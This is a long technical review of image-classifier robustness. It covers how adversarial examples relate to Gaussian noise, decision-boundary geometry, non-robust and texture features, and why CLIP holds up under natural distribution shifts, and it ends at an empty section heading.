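The theorem does not reproduce the actual lines very closely. Its line passes through zero on the probit scale, so a classifier that scores 50% on the old source also scores 50% on the new one. On the fitted line for ImageNetV2, 50% corresponds to about 38%. An exact match was unlikely because ImageNet has 1,000 classes rather than two. Miller and colleagues also say that their model cannot predict which real shifts will produce a line.

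### From errors in noise to a nearby boundary

Ford and colleagues begin with a photograph that a network labels correctly and add Gaussian noise to every colour value. The network mislabels some of the noisy copies. They ask how close the nearest mislabelled image must be to the clean photograph, given how often the noise causes errors.

Suppose the boundary is flat near the photograph and lies at a distance r. Noise with standard deviation σ pushes the photograph in all directions at once, but only the push at right angles to the boundary can carry it across. That push follows an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are. A noisy copy comes out wrong when the push exceeds r, so the error rate e is Φ(−r/σ). Solving for the distance gives

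$$r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(e)$$

If colour values run from 0 to 1, the noise has σ = 0.1 (about 25 of the usual 255 levels) and the classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong, the boundary is 0.23 away, because the inverse normal of 0.01 is −2.33. The typical length of the noise is σ times the square root of the number of colour values, which is 39 for an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values. The nearest error is therefore about 167 times closer than a typical noisy copy. A change of length 0.23 spread evenly over the picture would alter each colour value by about 0.15 levels.

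This classifier is right on 99% of pictures with heavy, obvious noise, yet an invisible change can still fool it. According to Ford and colleagues, a flat boundary and a small error rate in noise are enough to explain this, without any odd folds or pockets in the boundary.

Improving accuracy in noise moves the boundary farther away, but slowly. If the error rate at σ = 0.1 fell from one in a hundred to one in a million, the distance to the boundary would grow only from 0.23 to 0.48. At one in a billion, it would be 0.60.

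A similar result holds for every possible classifier, whether or not its boundary is flat. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from 1975, if noise causes errors at a rate e below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(e) of an error. A flat boundary reaches this limit exactly, so for a given error rate in noise, it is the hardest boundary to attack from a typical noisy copy.

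The inequality applies to noisy copies, however, not to the clean photograph. If a network erred on every image more than 39 away from the photograph and no others, many noisy copies would be very close to an error, but small attacks on the photograph itself would fail. Ford and colleagues could infer adversarial examples near clean photographs from errors in noise only if real boundaries were roughly flat, so they had to test that.

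Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) had closed this gap for one artificial dataset, made of two concentric spheres in many dimensions. They proved that for any model with a given error rate, the average distance from an ordinary data point to the nearest error cannot exceed a certain limit. The networks they trained came close to that limit. Nobody has a comparable proof for photographs, because it would require an exact description of which photographs occur and how often.

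### What Ford and colleagues measured

The experiments used five networks, all from 2019 or earlier: three for CIFAR-10 (trained normally, on noisy pictures, and adversarially) and two for ImageNet (trained normally and on noisy pictures). For each test picture, the researchers found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. For most pictures, the distance to the error was close to what the flat-boundary formula predicted. The formula was least accurate for the adversarially trained network, whose errors were further away than predicted.

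Ford and colleagues also measured the distance to the nearest error from 1,000 noisy copies of each picture. For all five networks, this distance was already close to the limit set by the isoperimetric inequality. They concluded that, on CIFAR-10, adversarial training helps networks resist small perturbations mainly by reducing their errors on noisy images.

If attacks and noise are the same problem, a defence against one should also help against the other, and to a fair extent it did. Training on noisy pictures made networks somewhat harder to attack, and adversarial training improved accuracy on noisy pictures. Several published ImageNet defences that had already failed against stronger attacks also failed to improve accuracy with noise, so a simple noise test could have revealed their weakness.

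Training on noisy pictures and adversarial training both lowered accuracy on some corruptions. Training an ImageNet network on noisy pictures raised its accuracy on Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5%, but lowered its accuracy on fog from 60.0% to 54.0% and on reduced contrast from 45.2% to 39.0%. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced accuracy on the most severe contrast change from 85.7% to 55.3%. Fog and low contrast alter large areas of a picture together, whereas the added noise changes each colour value independently.

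Training on noisy pictures also does not eliminate errors on new noisy pictures. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training pictures but only 77.5% on noisy test pictures. The formula implies that many nearby errors remained.

A subtle change can do a lot of damage even when no attacker chose it. The noise-trained ImageNet network was 57% accurate on pictures with the most severe Gaussian noise, but only 10% accurate on the public version of the same test, which stores the noisy pictures as compressed JPEG files. People can barely see the difference between the two versions, and nobody had designed the compression to fool this network. Compression isn't a random direction in the theorem's sense, because it changes all pictures in a similar, structured way.

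### How both readings can be right

The classifier in the worked case fits Ford and colleagues' formula exactly. Its error rate is 2.3% and the noise is 1, and minus the inverse normal of 0.023 is 2, which is the distance from its class mean to the boundary. Moving the mean by 3 against the classifier has the same effect as an attack of length 3 on every input. So one classifier can be 97.7% accurate, lose very little accuracy under a random shift, lose a calculable amount when the signal weakens, and fail badly under attack.

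Ford and colleagues relate a classifier's errors in noise to how far an attack must move an image. In Miller and colleagues' model, extra noise of this sort counts as an increase in γ, one of the ordinary changes that move all classifiers along a line. Doubling the noise in the worked case would reduce accuracy from 97.7% to 84.1%, a loss that is predictable like those from the other ordinary changes.

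Ford and colleagues' argument implies that a network with nearly flat boundaries that makes errors in noise is very likely to have adversarial examples too. It leaves open whether a network with adversarial examples near every photograph will do well on new photographs. The weak correlation between corruption robustness and performance on ImageNetV2 suggests that conclusions about noise often don't extend to a new photographer's choice of subjects. "One phenomenon" is therefore a good description of attacks and Gaussian noise, but too broad for distribution shift in general.

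*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) studies a case between random and chosen changes, in which an attacker can search freely but only within m randomly chosen directions out of d. If the boundary is flat enough, this attacker needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times as long as an unrestricted attacker does. For an ImageNet picture, this factor is 388 with a single random direction but only 10 with a random 1% of the directions. In the example above, an attacker with 1% of the directions would need a change of length 2.3, which is still much smaller than noise of length 39. Limiting an attacker to a small part of the space is therefore a poor defence if the attacker can still search within it.

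### Where real boundaries bend

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reproduce four flat slices through image space, all passing close to the same data point, and mark a deep network's boundary on each. The boundary is strongly curved in two of them and flat in another. In the slice along two random directions it is far away. A flat-boundary formula can at best be an approximation that suits some directions better than others. (The analysis in *Robustness of classifiers* is a little more forgiving than it sounds, since it limits the curvature only between pairs of classes and not across the whole boundary.)

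Ford and colleagues added noise of 0.08 to copies of a panda picture, and an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of them "miniature poodle". The formula puts the nearest poodle error 0.246 away, which agrees well with the 0.189 found by an attack. But an attack that could target any class found an image labelled "indri", a kind of lemur, only 0.024 away. If the boundary with the indri class were flat, about 38% of the noisy copies would be labelled indri. Either the network had very low confidence in its label for this panda, or the boundary bends away from the panda on both sides of the point the attack found.

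A network can also resist small attacks better than its performance in noise would suggest. One network adversarially trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, resisted such attacks better than an ordinary network but was no better at classifying noisy images. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a decision boundary that is far from flat.

### Exponential misalignment

Flat boundaries explain why a small chosen change can fool a classifier when random noise is mostly harmless, but they don't explain why a photograph of a dog lies so close to "cat", "truck" and every other class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli proposed in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026) that a network confidently assigns far too many different images to each class.

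They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible images to which the network gives that class with a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start from an image of pure random noise and adjust the colour values to raise the class probability until it passes 0.9. After collecting many such images, they estimate how many independent directions the set extends in. Their main measure is the participation ratio

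$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where each λ is the variance of the samples along one of their principal directions. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. With two directions whose variances are 1 and 0.1, it is about 1.2.

| Pictures | Network | Dimensions in total | Machine's set for a class | Natural photographs of a class |
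|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10, undefended | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | most robust networks tested | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50, undefended | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| Scenes such as bedrooms | CLIP ViT-B/32, zero-shot | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch exponential misalignment because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. When they gave CLIP a string of random letters in place of a class name, the resulting set was as large as the one for "a photo of a bedroom".

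They connect dimension to attacks with a toy model in which the class is a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a D-dimensional space. The expected squared distance from a random image to it is roughly

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{d/6} - R\Big\}^2$$

where R is an average of the ellipsoid's radii. For D = 3,072, the left-hand term is about 510 if the ellipsoid has 10 dimensions and only 2 if it has 3,060. An ellipsoid with even one dimension fewer than the whole space has no volume in it, so a random image will practically never land on it. A set can thus be close to every image and still almost impossible to hit by accident, which is the combination that needs explaining.

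The theory predicts that networks that are harder to attack will have sets with fewer dimensions that lie further from any given image. Salvatore and colleagues found both trends across 18 CIFAR-10 networks with adversarial accuracies from 0% to above 70%, and again on ImageNet. In most cases the sampled images looked like noise. For one of the most robust networks, with an adversarial accuracy of 71.07%, a few samples were recognisable as a horse, a dog and a deer. These came from classes with participation ratios between 80 and 140. A network with an adversarial accuracy of 43.21% produced no recognisable images, and its participation ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016.

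The measurements support the theory less than they first seem to. Every sample starts as random noise, which varies equally in all directions. If a tiny adjustment is enough for a network to classify the noise confidently as a cat, the finished samples are still almost pure noise, so they will have a high participation ratio. A million images of untouched noise would score about 3,060 on the CIFAR-10 measure, the same as the undefended network. The short distance therefore partly accounts for the high dimension, and their agreement supports the theory less than two independent measurements would.

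The comparison with people has a similar weakness. Salvatore and colleagues used natural photographs as a stand-in for human perception, which they did not measure. People also recognise a dog in a drawing, in a badly faded print and under a layer of faint noise. The noisy versions alone extend in every direction of image space, though only slightly. A fair human counterpart to the machine's set would include all of these images. It would have more than 10 or 20 dimensions, but how many more depends on how dimension is measured.

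The confidence threshold is also stricter for robust networks. Undefended networks often give 95% confidence or more to ordinary pictures they label correctly, but the robust ones typically give 60% to 70%, so a threshold of 0.9 selects unusually confident images for them. CLIP's threshold, a similarity of 0.6 between image and text, is about twice what real photographs usually reach. The researchers also left out networks whose defences obstruct the gradient, and the search failed for one class in each of two networks. Their second measure of dimension, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gives only lower bounds, though the ranking of networks stayed the same as they added samples.

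All of this evidence is correlational and comes from existing networks, most of them adversarially trained in some way. A much better test of whether high dimension causes the vulnerability would be to train a network specifically to shrink its perceptual manifolds and then attack it.

*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper with two of the same authors, estimated the dimension of the set of images that a network confidently assigns to each class. It did this by searching for such images within random flat slices of image space. A slice usually meets a set only if their dimensions add up to at least that of the whole space, so the smallest slice in which the search succeeds gives an estimate of the set's dimension. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimate for every class was above 3,000 out of 3,072, in line with the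 2026 figures. But across networks, higher accuracy and better resistance to image corruptions went with more dimensions, not fewer.

The results may conflict partly because the two methods measure different properties of a set. The kinds of robustness also differ, since the 2022 paper tested corruptions and the 2026 paper tested attacks. If both trends hold up, the size of these sets cannot be a single cause of both weaknesses, because larger sets would go with better results on corrupted pictures but worse results under attack.

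## Do the cues that adversarial examples exploit fail in new settings?

Geometry explains how a small change can move a photograph across a classifier's decision boundary, but not whether the change alters real evidence about the photograph's class. If it doesn't, the network has a flaw at that spot. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the change reverses real evidence, in patterns that people cannot see. If classifiers rely on such patterns, their accuracy on new photographs depends partly on whether the patterns are still associated with the same classes.

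### Evidence that a tiny change can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if it still does so after the worst change within the perturbation budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big]\geq\rho>0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\leq\epsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big]\geq\gamma>0$$

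A useful non-robust feature correlates with the correct label on average, but not after an adversary makes small changes to the pictures. Both correlations are averaged over pictures from the same source, so the definition doesn't specify how the feature behaves on pictures from other sources.

An invented example shows why ordinary training picks up such features. Suppose a classifier has two independent measurements of each picture. The coarse one averages 1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The fine one averages only 0.01 and −0.01, but its standard deviation is 0.005, so it separates the classes better. The best linear classifier weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance, so the coarse one gets a weight of 1 and the fine one gets 400.

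| Condition | Both measurements | Coarse measurement only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 98.7% | 84.1% |
| Attack of total length 0.02 | 9.0% | 83.6% |
| Random noise of 0.05 in each measurement | 59.8% | 84.1% |
| New pictures in which both measurements behave as before | 98.7% | 84.1% |

Using the fine measurement makes the classifier less accurate under attack and in noise, but more accurate on new pictures that preserve the measurement. Ilyas and colleagues analyse Gaussian classes of this general kind and show that adversarial training reduces the weight the classifier gives to fine measurements, as if they were noisier than they are.

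### Two altered training sets

To test this on photographs, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. For each training picture, they recorded the activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. They then adjusted the pixels of a different, randomly chosen picture until the network produced nearly the same activations, and gave the result the training picture's label. Features that the robust network does not use come from the random starting picture, so they are unrelated to the label.

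They trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way and tested it on unmodified pictures. As a control, they built a second set of pictures from an ordinary network's activations.

| Training pictures | Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Adversarial accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Adversarial accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
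| Original | adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt from the robust network | ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt from the ordinary network | ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

So a network can acquire modest resistance to attacks without seeing one, if its training pictures lack the features that attacks exploit. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the procedure with AutoAttack and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and measured an adversarial accuracy of 12.37%. When they trained on the rebuilt pictures with methods that do not use labels, adversarial accuracy fell as low as 0.23%.

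The other experiment keeps only the non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues altered each training picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen target class, then gave it that class's label. The whole training set looks mislabelled to a person. For example, a picture that plainly shows a dog might be labelled "cat".

They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on clean ones with their correct labels. With randomly chosen targets it scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and 87.9% on Restricted ImageNet, a set of nine animal groups such as dogs, birds and insects. (Dogs supply 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes behind those groups, so always answering "dog" might do quite well, but uniformly random labels would not teach a network to do that.)

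In a harder version, every picture of a class received the same wrong label, so all dogs might be labelled as frogs. A network that learned the visible features of dogs would then label unaltered dogs as frogs. The new network still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet. When Ilyas and colleagues instead used an adversarially trained network to alter the CIFAR-10 pictures, the new network had no strong non-robust features to learn from and learned the visible ones. Its accuracy was only 5.8%, and it gave 65.5% of the test pictures the wrong label that their class had received in training.

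### Why a mere defect would not teach anything

The networks in this experiment recognised real frogs, though they had never been trained on a correctly labelled one. If the attack had only exploited a quirk in one network's boundary, the altered dog images would have contained no information about frogs. A new network might have memorised those images, but there would be no reason to expect it to recognise real frogs. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical analysis, concludes that the features the attack exploits are useful predictors rather than products of overfitting to a particular training set.

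This also explains why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, because both have learned similar patterns from similar data. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the set with fixed wrong labels. The architectures that learned more from this set were fooled more often by the original network's adversarial examples.

Two replies from 2019, which Ilyas and colleagues discuss, limit the claim. Gabriel Goh showed that with random targets, a little of the accuracy can come from robust features, because the attack slightly alters these too. The fixed-label version is less open to this objection, since its visible features point to the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that do look like defects, because they do not fool other networks and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples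 can have other causes, and claim only that useful non-robust features are enough to produce them.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) offer a rival account in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and raising one slightly raises others. If an attacker raises each feature i by a small amount δᵢ, and that feature overlaps with a target feature by κᵢ, the target appears to rise by Σδᵢκᵢ. For example, raising a hundred unrelated features by 0.05 each, when each has an overlap of 0.1 with the target, adds 0.5 to the target. Ordinary pictures activate few features at once, so the interference stays small.

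In toy networks that squeezed 100 features into 20 units, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition generally meant more vulnerability, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. The evidence for real networks is weaker, because nobody can yet vary superposition in them and measure the effect on attacks. Gorton and Lewis instead trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a network's activations from a few features at a time, on ResNet-18s with different amounts of adversarial training. The reconstructions were better for the more robust networks, which is what less superposition would produce.

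Gorton and Lewis suggest that the relabelling experiment works because the attack activates mixtures of useful features, but they don't test this. If they are right, the fragility comes from how the network packs its features together, and the features themselves may be reliable in a new setting.

### Do these features survive a change of data?

In an appendix, Ilyas and colleagues report one direct test on a natural shift. They took the networks trained on relabelled pictures and tested them on CIFAR-10.1, the repeat of CIFAR-10 with new pictures from the same source. Accuracy fell from 63.3% on CIFAR-10 to 55% on CIFAR-10.1 for the network with random targets, and went from 43.7% to 44% for the one with fixed targets.

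The line that Baek and colleagues fitted for CIFAR-10.1 predicts accuracies of about 53% and 36%. The networks did at least that well, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because mixing random guesses into a good classifier's predictions also puts it above the line. More importantly, the networks kept most of their accuracy, so the patterns they had learned were not specific to the original test set. However, the shift is mild, since the image size and the ten classes are the same and the cameras are much the same.

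Non-robust features do much worse when the shift damages the picture. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment with random targets on five sets of small medical pictures. They report balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight. Networks trained only on non-robust features scored 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. Under synthetic shifts such as blur, noise, compression and altered contrast, their accuracy fell to just above chance on every set except the pneumonia one.

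Adversarially trained networks scored higher than ordinary networks on corrupted images but lower on clean ones. On tissue slides, they scored 45.78% against 24.89% on corrupted images and 76.08% against 88.55% on clean ones. On retinal scans, they scored 60.90% against 27.72% on corrupted images and 72.60% against 82.90% on clean ones.

These large differences are the best recent evidence that the cues attackers exploit also fail without an attacker. But a blur filter erases fine patterns regardless of what they indicate, much as the noise did in the invented example. Showing that fine patterns indicate different things at different hospitals would require slides from another hospital, which Mouton and colleagues list as future work. They also did not train any network on corrupted pictures, a remedy that takes less computation and might have narrowed the gap.

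Li and colleagues disputed the word "useful", arguing that a truly useful feature should help under different ways of training, as the features people use presumably would. Besides ordinary training with labels, they tried three methods that learn from pictures alone: matching altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. After each, they trained a simple classifier on what the network had learned. They divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieves with the original pictures, and took the lowest of the four ratios. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio was 0.791 for pictures rebuilt from robust features and 0.307 for pictures rebuilt from non-robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods.

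This is good evidence that training with labels makes classifiers especially likely to use these patterns. It does not show that the patterns would fail in a new setting, because Li and colleagues changed the training method but kept the source of the test pictures the same. A pattern could reliably distinguish frogs from dogs in every photograph and still not help a model fill in a hidden patch. Li and colleagues call non-robust features "paradigm-wise shortcuts", which is fair if "shortcut" is not taken to mean that the pattern must mislead on new photographs.

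### When shape and texture disagree

Texture is a larger and more familiar cue. According to Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, many researchers believe that networks are brittle under distribution shift because they rely on spurious correlations, including texture and background. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) made pictures whose texture and shape point to different classes, using style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface appearance of another. In their best-known example, a cat has the skin of an elephant. People mostly go by the shape in such pictures, but a standard ResNet-50 gave the cat picture a probability of 63.9% for "Indian elephant", 26.4% for a lemur and 9.6% for a black swan.

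The preference for texture came partly from the training data. The same ResNet-50 learned to rely on shape when Geirhos and colleagues trained it on a version of ImageNet in random artistic styles, where texture no longer predicts the class. The result is therefore hard to extend to today's larger models, which differ in training as well as size. In January 2026, *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* still treated shape bias as something to induce in convolutional networks. CLIP's lower accuracy on sketches could reflect a remaining dependence on texture, but sketches also lack colour and background. Only a cue-conflict test on the larger models themselves can separate these explanations.

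Texture differs from non-robust features, although both are local and networks use both. People can see a texture such as elephant skin, and changing each colour value by four levels will not add that texture to a picture of a cat. A texture can therefore survive an attack and still be missing from a drawing. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, found that some training methods consistently help when a shift alters texture or local image statistics, but do not help when photographs come from other parts of the world.

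### Coarse and fine detail

Researchers can define "fine detail" precisely by writing a picture as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are the broad waves that make up a sky or a large dark shape, and high frequencies are the narrow waves that make up fur, grain and sharp edges. Fog and reduced contrast mostly affect the low frequencies. Pixel noise affects all frequencies but does the most damage to the high ones, where photographs have little energy.

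Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, used this description to explain why resistance to noise in one band of frequencies can reduce accuracy on disturbances in another. Ford and colleagues' noise-trained ImageNet network, for example, got better on noise but worse on fog and low contrast. A network that relies less on fine detail must rely more on coarse detail, which fog corrupts. This trade-off varies between networks. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the frequencies to which a network is most sensitive depend on the data set, the training method and the architecture.

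Fine detail may also mislead a network on unaltered pictures. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 ImageNet test photographs. Both networks were right on 66.14% of them, only the ordinary one on 10.00%, and only the adversarially trained one on 4.28%. The paper calls these last 2,140 photographs jammed, on the theory that their non-robust features steer the ordinary network away from the correct answer.

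Filtering out the high frequencies let the ordinary network classify 31.8% of the jammed pictures correctly. Transplanting the high frequencies of a jammed picture into another photograph made the network repeat its original wrong answer only 0.17% of the time, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. So the high frequencies mislead the network only in combination with the rest of the picture they came from.

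Some recovery is expected, because Zhang and colleagues selected the jammed pictures so that the ordinary network scores 0% on them, and any alteration that changes some of its answers can only raise that score. Many of the pictures may be borderline. Cropping 2% from the edges removed 738 of them from the jammed group and brought in 873 others, and different architectures mostly had different jammed pictures. Comparing two ordinary networks would show how much of the recovery is routine disagreement.

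The filter corrected the networks' answers on about 680 jammed pictures but caused errors on about 4,900 that both networks had got right. So some fine detail probably does work against the correct answer, but on ordinary ImageNet photographs fine detail helps far more often. The main experiments use no shifted data, so they cannot show whether it hurts more often than it helps in a new setting.

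### Three kinds of cue

Much of the disagreement comes from treating cues that an attacker can reverse as the same thing as cues that stop working on new data. The term "non-robust" adds to the confusion because researchers use it for both. *Predicting with High Correlation Features* (Arpit, Xiong and Socher, 2019) uses it for spurious cues, such as the colour of digits in a tinted version of MNIST. Existing training methods overfitted to the colour and failed when it changed. But the colour is easy to see, and an attacker limited to small changes to the image could not remove it, so it would count as robust under Ilyas and colleagues' definition.

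Keeping the two properties apart gives at least three kinds of cue:

| Kind of cue | Can a small attack reverse it? | Does it still predict the class on new data? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile but stable | yes | yes | the invisible patterns in CIFAR-10 that still gave 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 |
| Robust but spurious | no | no | the grass behind a cow, once the cow is on a beach |
| Neither fragile nor spurious | no | yes | the outline of a dog, in a photograph or a drawing |

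Inferring unreliability from adversarial examples requires a fourth kind of cue, one that is both fragile and spurious. The fine patterns in Mouton and colleagues' tissue slides come closest, at least when the shift is blur or noise. We don't know how common such cues are in natural shifts. The answer will also depend on the shift, because a pattern that still predicts the label in a second batch of photographs from the same website may not do so in images from a new scanner.

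Adversarial training discourages a network from using any cue that the attacker can reverse, whether or not the cue is stable across settings. It can therefore stop the network from using fine patterns that would have kept working on new photographs, yet still let it rely on the background, such as grass when identifying a cow.

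## Do larger and more varied training sets improve generalisation or only widen what is familiar?

The largest gains on natural shifts have come from changing the training images, rather than from adversarial training, which changes the patterns a network can rely on. In 2021, CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, lost far less accuracy on sketches, renditions and unusual viewpoints than classifiers trained on ImageNet. This could mean that CLIP generalises better, or that its training set already included drawings and unusual viewpoints.

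### How CLIP learns from captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, searched the web for pictures whose accompanying text contained one of 500,000 words and phrases, and kept at most 20,000 pairs for each. An image network turns each picture into a vector, and a text network does the same for each caption. At every training step the networks receive 32,768 pairs and have to work out which caption belongs to which picture. With s_ij for the cosine similarity between picture i and caption j, N for the number of pairs and γ for a learned scale called the temperature, the loss is

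$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\gamma}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\gamma}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\gamma}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\gamma}}\right]$$

The left-hand term is the cross-entropy loss for picking the right caption for picture i, and the right-hand term is the loss for picking the right picture for caption i. Training therefore moves matching pairs closer together and the rest further apart.

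To classify a new picture x, the user writes each class name into a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" and lets the text network turn it into a vector t_y. The probability of class y, in the notation of Huang and colleagues, is

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\cos(f(x),\,t_y)/\gamma}}{\sum_{y'}e^{\cos(f(x),\,t_{y'})/\gamma}}$$

where f(x) is the picture's vector. Suppose γ is 0.01, the lowest value that Radford and colleagues allowed, and there are two classes. A picture with a similarity of 0.30 to "dog" and 0.27 to "wolf" gets a probability of 95% for "dog". Small differences in similarity thus decide the label.

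### Equal on ImageNet, unequal elsewhere

The best CLIP model scored 76.2% on ImageNet without using its labels, the same as a ResNet-101 trained on them. On seven natural shifts, the ResNet-101 made five times as many mistakes as on ImageNet. CLIP models reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%. On ImageNetV2, the trend line predicts 64.3% for a classifier that scores 76.2% on ImageNet. CLIP scored 70.1%, which gives it an effective robustness of 5.8 points above that prediction.

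Radford and colleagues also compared CLIP with two stronger networks trained on extra pictures before or alongside ImageNet. The last column shows CLIP with a new final layer trained on ImageNet's labels.

| Test set | EfficientNet-L2 (Noisy Student) | ResNeXt-101 (Instagram pictures) | CLIP, zero-shot | CLIP, ImageNet final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 88.3% | 86.4% | 76.2% | 85.4% |
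| ImageNetV2 | 80.2% | 78.0% | 70.1% | 75.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 74.7% | 80.0% | 88.9% | 84.2% |
| ObjectNet | 68.5% | 57.8% | 72.3% | 66.2% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 47.6% | 59.1% | 60.2% | 57.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 84.9% | 68.4% | 77.2% | 75.3% |
| Single YouTube frames | 67.7% | 68.9% | 95.2% | 68.7% |

EfficientNet-L2 was more accurate than CLIP on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A, and the Instagram network came within about a percentage point of CLIP on sketches.

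The big difference on YouTube frames comes mostly from class names. ImageNet has no class for "person", so an ImageNet classifier is marked correct on a person only if it predicts "baseball player", "bridegroom" or "scuba diver". CLIP can use the word "person". When Radford and colleagues made CLIP use the ImageNet classes too, its zero-shot accuracy on video frames was about the same as with the new final layer.

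### Which ingredient matters

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training pictures, their source, captions in training, text prompts in testing, and the contrastive loss (which pulls matching pairs together). The number of pictures was already an unlikely cause, because earlier experiments had shown that training on random subsets of a dataset moves a model along the trend line but not off it.

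One study separated the effect of captions from that of pictures by recovering the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training photographs. The class name appears in this text for 94% of them. The researchers trained one network on the captions with CLIP's method and another on the ordinary labels, using the same photographs and image architecture. Both networks roughly followed the trend of standard ImageNet classifiers, and neither came close to the effective robustness of the original CLIP. The caption-trained network scored 31.5% on ImageNet and 24.0% on ImageNetV2, where the trend line predicts about 22%. It scored 2.7% on sketches. Starting from CLIP's text network, which had already learned from 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

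Fang and colleagues ran the opposite experiment, keeping the web pictures and removing most of the language. They used YFCC, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures. They started with a network that had learned from the pictures alone, by matching altered copies of the same picture, and trained it as an ordinary classifier on the 11.4% of pictures whose title or description contained exactly one ImageNet class name. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on all the pictures and captions. The two networks had similar effective robustness.

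The other candidates did no better. Over a hundred experiments with different prompts produced only the kind of effective robustness that comes from mixing in random guesses. Networks trained on ImageNet with various contrastive losses stayed close to the line.

That leaves the source of the pictures, which Fang and colleagues describe as "more diverse". Their experiments give stronger evidence that the source matters than that its diversity does, because YFCC differs from ImageNet in subjects, styles and how its makers chose the pictures, and the experiments did not vary these separately. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports the same division across more datasets. CLIP models trained on any of six web collections are robust to the ImageNet shifts, but those trained on captioned ImageNet photographs are not.

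Feuer and colleagues came to a different conclusion in their survey of published models. Every model that met their absolute standard for natural shifts had a large network and had trained for long enough on roughly 400 million or more picture-text pairs, and they treated training on pictures with text as a requirement. But these properties tend to occur together in published models, so the controlled experiments are better evidence. They suggest that captions matter mainly because they make it easy to assemble a varied set of pictures.

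A model trained without captions also supports this. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021), Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues took a network trained on JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million labelled pictures, and mapped its classes to ImageNet's without further training. Its ImageNet accuracy was about five points below CLIP's, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was about the same.

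### Measuring from the right starting point

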